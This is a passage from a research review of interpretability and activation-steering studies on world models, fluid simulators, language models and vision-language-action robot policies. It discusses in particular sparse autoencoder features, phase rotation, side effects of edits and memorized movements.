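Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained the world model DreamerV3 on videos of a frictionless pendulum. He then searched its internal state for a quantity C that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings. The search minimised this ratio:

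average variance of C within a trajectory / total variance of C

The search used no physical labels, but in all three trained models it found a quantity whose correlation with the true energy was about 0.97. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because the same search found quantities with correlations of up to 0.91 in untrained models. A more convincing control used models trained on a damped pendulum, which loses energy. In those models, the search found nothing that stayed constant, and the correlation was below 0.1.

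When the models predicted 50 steps ahead without seeing new frames, C began to drift. Bao corrected the state z after every step:

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C / ‖∇C‖²

Here C₀ is the starting value, ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. At the highest strength tested, 0.4, the correction reduced the error in the predicted images by 2.9–3.5%. Applying the same correction to random polynomials usually increased the error, with a median increase of 53.9%.

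The improvement is small, and Bao measured it on the trajectories he had used to find C. It was also specific to C in only two of the three models. In the third model, three of the 20 random polynomials did better than C across the range of strengths, and the best reduced the error by 21.9%. Bao doesn't know why that model differs.

Bao's result is compatible with Liao and Cao's, though the two may seem to conflict. Energy is a function of angle and velocity, so moving the state back to the right energy also changes the angle or velocity it encodes. The predictions could improve because the encoded angle and velocity are more accurate, even if the model has no separate variable for energy. Bao's experiment shows that errors in energy affect the predictions. To show that the model computes with energy, one would have to change the encoded energy in a way that the encoded angle and velocity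 don't account for.

### Steering an oscillation

When a fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices break away from alternate sides and the wake swings back and forth. A neural simulator may predict the right vortices but gradually get their timing wrong. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried to correct the timing by editing SAE features, without retraining the simulator.

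Language-model researchers usually steer by multiplying one feature by a constant, adding a constant to it or fixing its value. None of these can shift an oscillation in time. Suppose two features together describe the swing, with values c₁ = A cos φ and c₂ = A sin φ, measured from their averages. Here A is the size of the swing and φ is its phase, the point it has reached in the cycle. Moving the swing forward by an angle Δ requires

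c₁′ = c₁ cos Δ − c₂ sin Δ

c₂′ = c₁ sin Δ + c₂ cos Δ

If A = 1, shifting the phase by a quarter cycle at φ = 0 means changing (c₁, c₂) from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so c₁ must fall by 1 and c₂ must rise by 1. A quarter cycle later, the same shift must change (0, 1) to (−1, 0), so both must fall by 1. Neither multiplying c₁ and c₂ by constants nor adding constants to them produces both changes. The cup on its spring has the same problem, because changing its position without changing its velocity usually changes the size of the swing as well as its timing.

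Hu and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of atoms that oscillated at the same frequency, about a quarter cycle apart. They rotated each pair by an angle that varied smoothly over 120 frames. The target was the simulator's own prediction, shifted by eight frames, or about a third of a cycle. They made the same edits to principal components and to the simulator's raw activations.

| Edit | Share of the error removed |
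| --- | --- |
| Rotating pairs of SAE atoms | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw activations | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to SAE atoms | 0.0% |
| Multiplying SAE atoms by a constant | −118.6% |
| Fixing SAE atoms at a constant | −494.1% |

The SAE's advantage held across all the settings Hu and colleagues tried. But they tested only one flow and one time shift, and they chose the settings on the same trajectory they used for the final scores. The SAE also gave them 1,024 features to pair up, compared with 128 in each of the other two cases. The result for multiplication is suspicious, because they optimised the constant, and a constant of 1 would have left the error unchanged. The optimisation probably failed, so the −118.6% result makes multiplication look worse than it has to be.

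The successful edit doesn't identify the individual atoms either. The experiment supports the claim that the SAE found a plane where the oscillation takes place, but any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane would allow the same edit, because the order of two rotations in a plane doesn't matter.

*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains a second policy to make the edits. At every step, this policy receives the current values of selected SAE features and information about the task, then determines how to change those features, leaving the others unchanged. The policy can learn to compensate for the side effects of its own edits, so a group of robots could behave as intended even if every feature mixed several variables.

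### Separate features with overlapping effects

To measure such side effects, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on two language models' activations for these sentences. By the usual correlational scores, the features looked well separated: most tracked only one of the four properties, although a probe needed at least ten features to predict a property well.

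Mueller and colleagues then picked the most influential atom for each value of a property, such as "past tense" or "science". They set it to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the model's last layer to see what had changed. They scored each atom's selectivity as

change in the intended value / total change in the values of all other properties

where each change is the absolute change in log-probability. When the properties were almost uncorrelated in the SAE's training data, the average selectivity was only 0.25–0.33. The total change elsewhere was therefore three to four times the intended change. Since it adds up roughly seven to nine other values, a typical side effect was perhaps half as large as the intended effect. Some atoms did much better, and the best in each SAE scored between 0.74 and 1.21.

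Steering two atoms together also had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.93 or higher. This doesn't show that each atom controls its own variable. For example, if one atom raises p by 1 and b by 0.5, and another raises p by 0.5 and b by 1, steering both raises each variable by 1.5. The effects add, even though each atom changes both variables.

An edit of five times the normal maximum is extreme, and gentler edits might have fewer side effects. Steering one atom is also a severe test when a property is spread over ten. But people who steer with SAEs often turn up a single atom, and in these experiments correlational scores predicted the effects poorly.

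### Choosing features in robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the bowl", and produces a robot's movements. Its output can't be read like a sentence, so a feature's meaning is harder to guess. Editing a feature may also make the robot fail many steps later. The most informative tests are therefore closed-loop, meaning the robot carries out each edited action and the policy responds to the result.

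Researchers could steer robot policies before they had SAEs for them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* used directions found inside the networks to influence behaviour in simulation and on a real robot arm. The studies from 2026 mostly use SAEs and differ in how they choose which features to edit.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) recorded how many episodes each feature appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strong it is. A classifier used these statistics to separate general features from memorized ones, and the researchers named features by comparing their activity with video of the robot. Steering showed that some features affect behaviour. According to Grant, Zhao and Wang's *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), steering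 on a real robot changed which object the policy π0.5 chose when the instruction was empty.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the robot's behaviour to rank SAE features. Their method marks the moments when the gripper's path bends and groups similar moments into events such as grasping or releasing. It then scores each feature by whether its activity jumps, rises or falls at these events. They compared the top-scoring features with the most active features on average and with random ones.

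Jin and colleagues edited one feature at a time and left unchanged the part of the activation that the SAE can't reconstruct. The table gives the share of simulated tasks the robot completed after they set a feature to zero. The action expert is the part of π0.5 that generates movements.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Feature tied to events | Feature with high average activity | Random feature |
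| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, choosing features by events clearly helped, but in the action expert, removing almost any prominent feature stopped the robot from working. This shows that the policy depends on these features, but gives little evidence of what they represent. Zeroing a strongly active feature also changes the activation more than zeroing a weak one, so the comparison with random features can't by itself show whether the damage comes from the feature's role or the size of the edit. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, removing features chosen for one task's events harmed other tasks nearly as much, so these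 features may be part of something as general as moving the arm.

Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLA policies and also found large differences between policies. Depending on the policy, deleting a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the concept–task combinations they tested. They think this is because several features jointly represent each concept. In most layers of π0.5's action expert, however, at least 40% of the deletions cut the success rate by half or more.

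An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still lose information the policy uses. When Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations in a middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction, the success rate fell from 68% to zero, although the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. Grant and colleagues found a similar problem with SAEs trained to give neighbouring moments similar codes. The codes became almost identical and still reconstructed the activations well, but the robots succeeded less often. An action can depend on small differences between neighbouring moments, and features that change slowly may miss them.

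### Steering without isolating a variable

Jin and colleagues also changed how a robot carried out a task without making it fail. In two bowl-placing tasks, they multiplied one feature of the action expert by 1.5. The robot lifted the bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task and 7.2 cm higher in the other, and it succeeded in all 50 trials.

The edits don't show that these features represent lift height. The first came from the random comparison group, so it had no special connection to the events. Jin and colleagues say that their edits can't isolate single variables, because the features may represent patterns of movement that many tasks share. A feature that made the arm move faster, or follow a wider arc, could also raise the bowl higher. Telling these apart would require measuring speed, path and grip along with height, and repeating the edit in a task where the robot doesn't have to lift anything.

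*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single atoms with blocks. Each block contributes a point in a small subspace, usually three-dimensional, and the sparsity rule switches the whole block on or off. A single block can therefore represent a quantity such as the gripper's position, which an SAE would split among several atoms.

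The researchers looked for features that could make a robot reach for an object other than the one named in its instruction. First, they replaced the whole activation with one recorded for the other object. They then added features until the features alone produced at least 75% of that effect, and removed any unnecessary ones. In the closed-loop test, the robot had to pick up an object and put it in a basket, while the edit redirected it, for example from an apple to a banana.

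The robot put the new object in the basket in 93.3% of 60 trials with blocks and in 75.0% with an SAE trained on the same data. Both methods edited two or three features on average, but each block has three coordinates, so the block edits changed more coordinates. Tests on single predictions had mixed results. When the researchers edited the policy's representation of the image, the SAE reproduced 97.3% of the full replacement's effect in new scenes, compared with 84.6% for ordinary blocks.

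These edits are more selective than the ones that raised the bowl, because the robot still had to find the new object, grasp it and carry out the rest of the instruction. But the rotation ambiguity remains inside each block, so a block for the gripper's position doesn't determine which axis is height. Editing the whole block could move the gripper to a chosen point, but changing only its height would first require labelled examples to find the right axis.

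### General features and memorized movements

A policy trained on a few demonstrations may learn where a block is, or it may learn to repeat a movement that ended at the block during training. Swann and colleagues report that fine-tuning on small data sets increases memorization, while larger data sets favour general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four activation statistics to divide general features further into those that describe the present and those that predict what will happen next, such as a feature that becomes active before the robot starts to lift.

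Such statistics are useful for sorting thousands of features, but they can be misleading. A feature for a rare object appears in few episodes, so it can look memorized even if it activates for that object anywhere. A feature that appears in every episode might still send the arm to a fixed place. One has to move the object to tell whether a feature is general or memorized.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* reports a block in π0.5 that was active at 56 of 81 labelled moments when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and at none of 25 during successful grasps. The researchers used the block to find similar moments in the training data, about 1.4% of the total, and trained a new policy without learning from the actions in them. When someone closed the gripper too early, the new policy took about 13 seconds to reopen it, compared with about 3 seconds for the unmodified policy. (The paper's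 text gives somewhat different times.) Its success rate in normal trials was no lower. The block helped the researchers find a behaviour across many demonstrations, but this test doesn't show that the original policy uses the block to recover.

Grant and colleagues make the strongest claim about memorization. They recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another. With π0.5, the robot's actions followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 simulated episodes. A real arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the insertion, and did so once in 48 trials with random edits of the same size. When the researchers moved the object by 10–15 cm, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates.

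The controls show that the effect comes from the content of the recorded activations. But the researchers inserted these activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position that produces an action. Little of the new scene can affect the movement after that point. They had also recorded the activations before the object moved, so the activations couldn't contain its new position. The arm would have gone to the old position even if the policy normally located objects perfectly. The experiment shows that these late layers specify a movement, but it doesn't show how the policy arrived at that movement.

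Grant and colleagues also cite evidence for memorization that doesn't depend on inserted activations. In one benchmark, π0.5's success rate fell to 38% or lower when objects were moved slightly. On their own robot arm, however, the policy without inserted activations went to the object's new position, so for that task and that distance it was still using what the camera showed.
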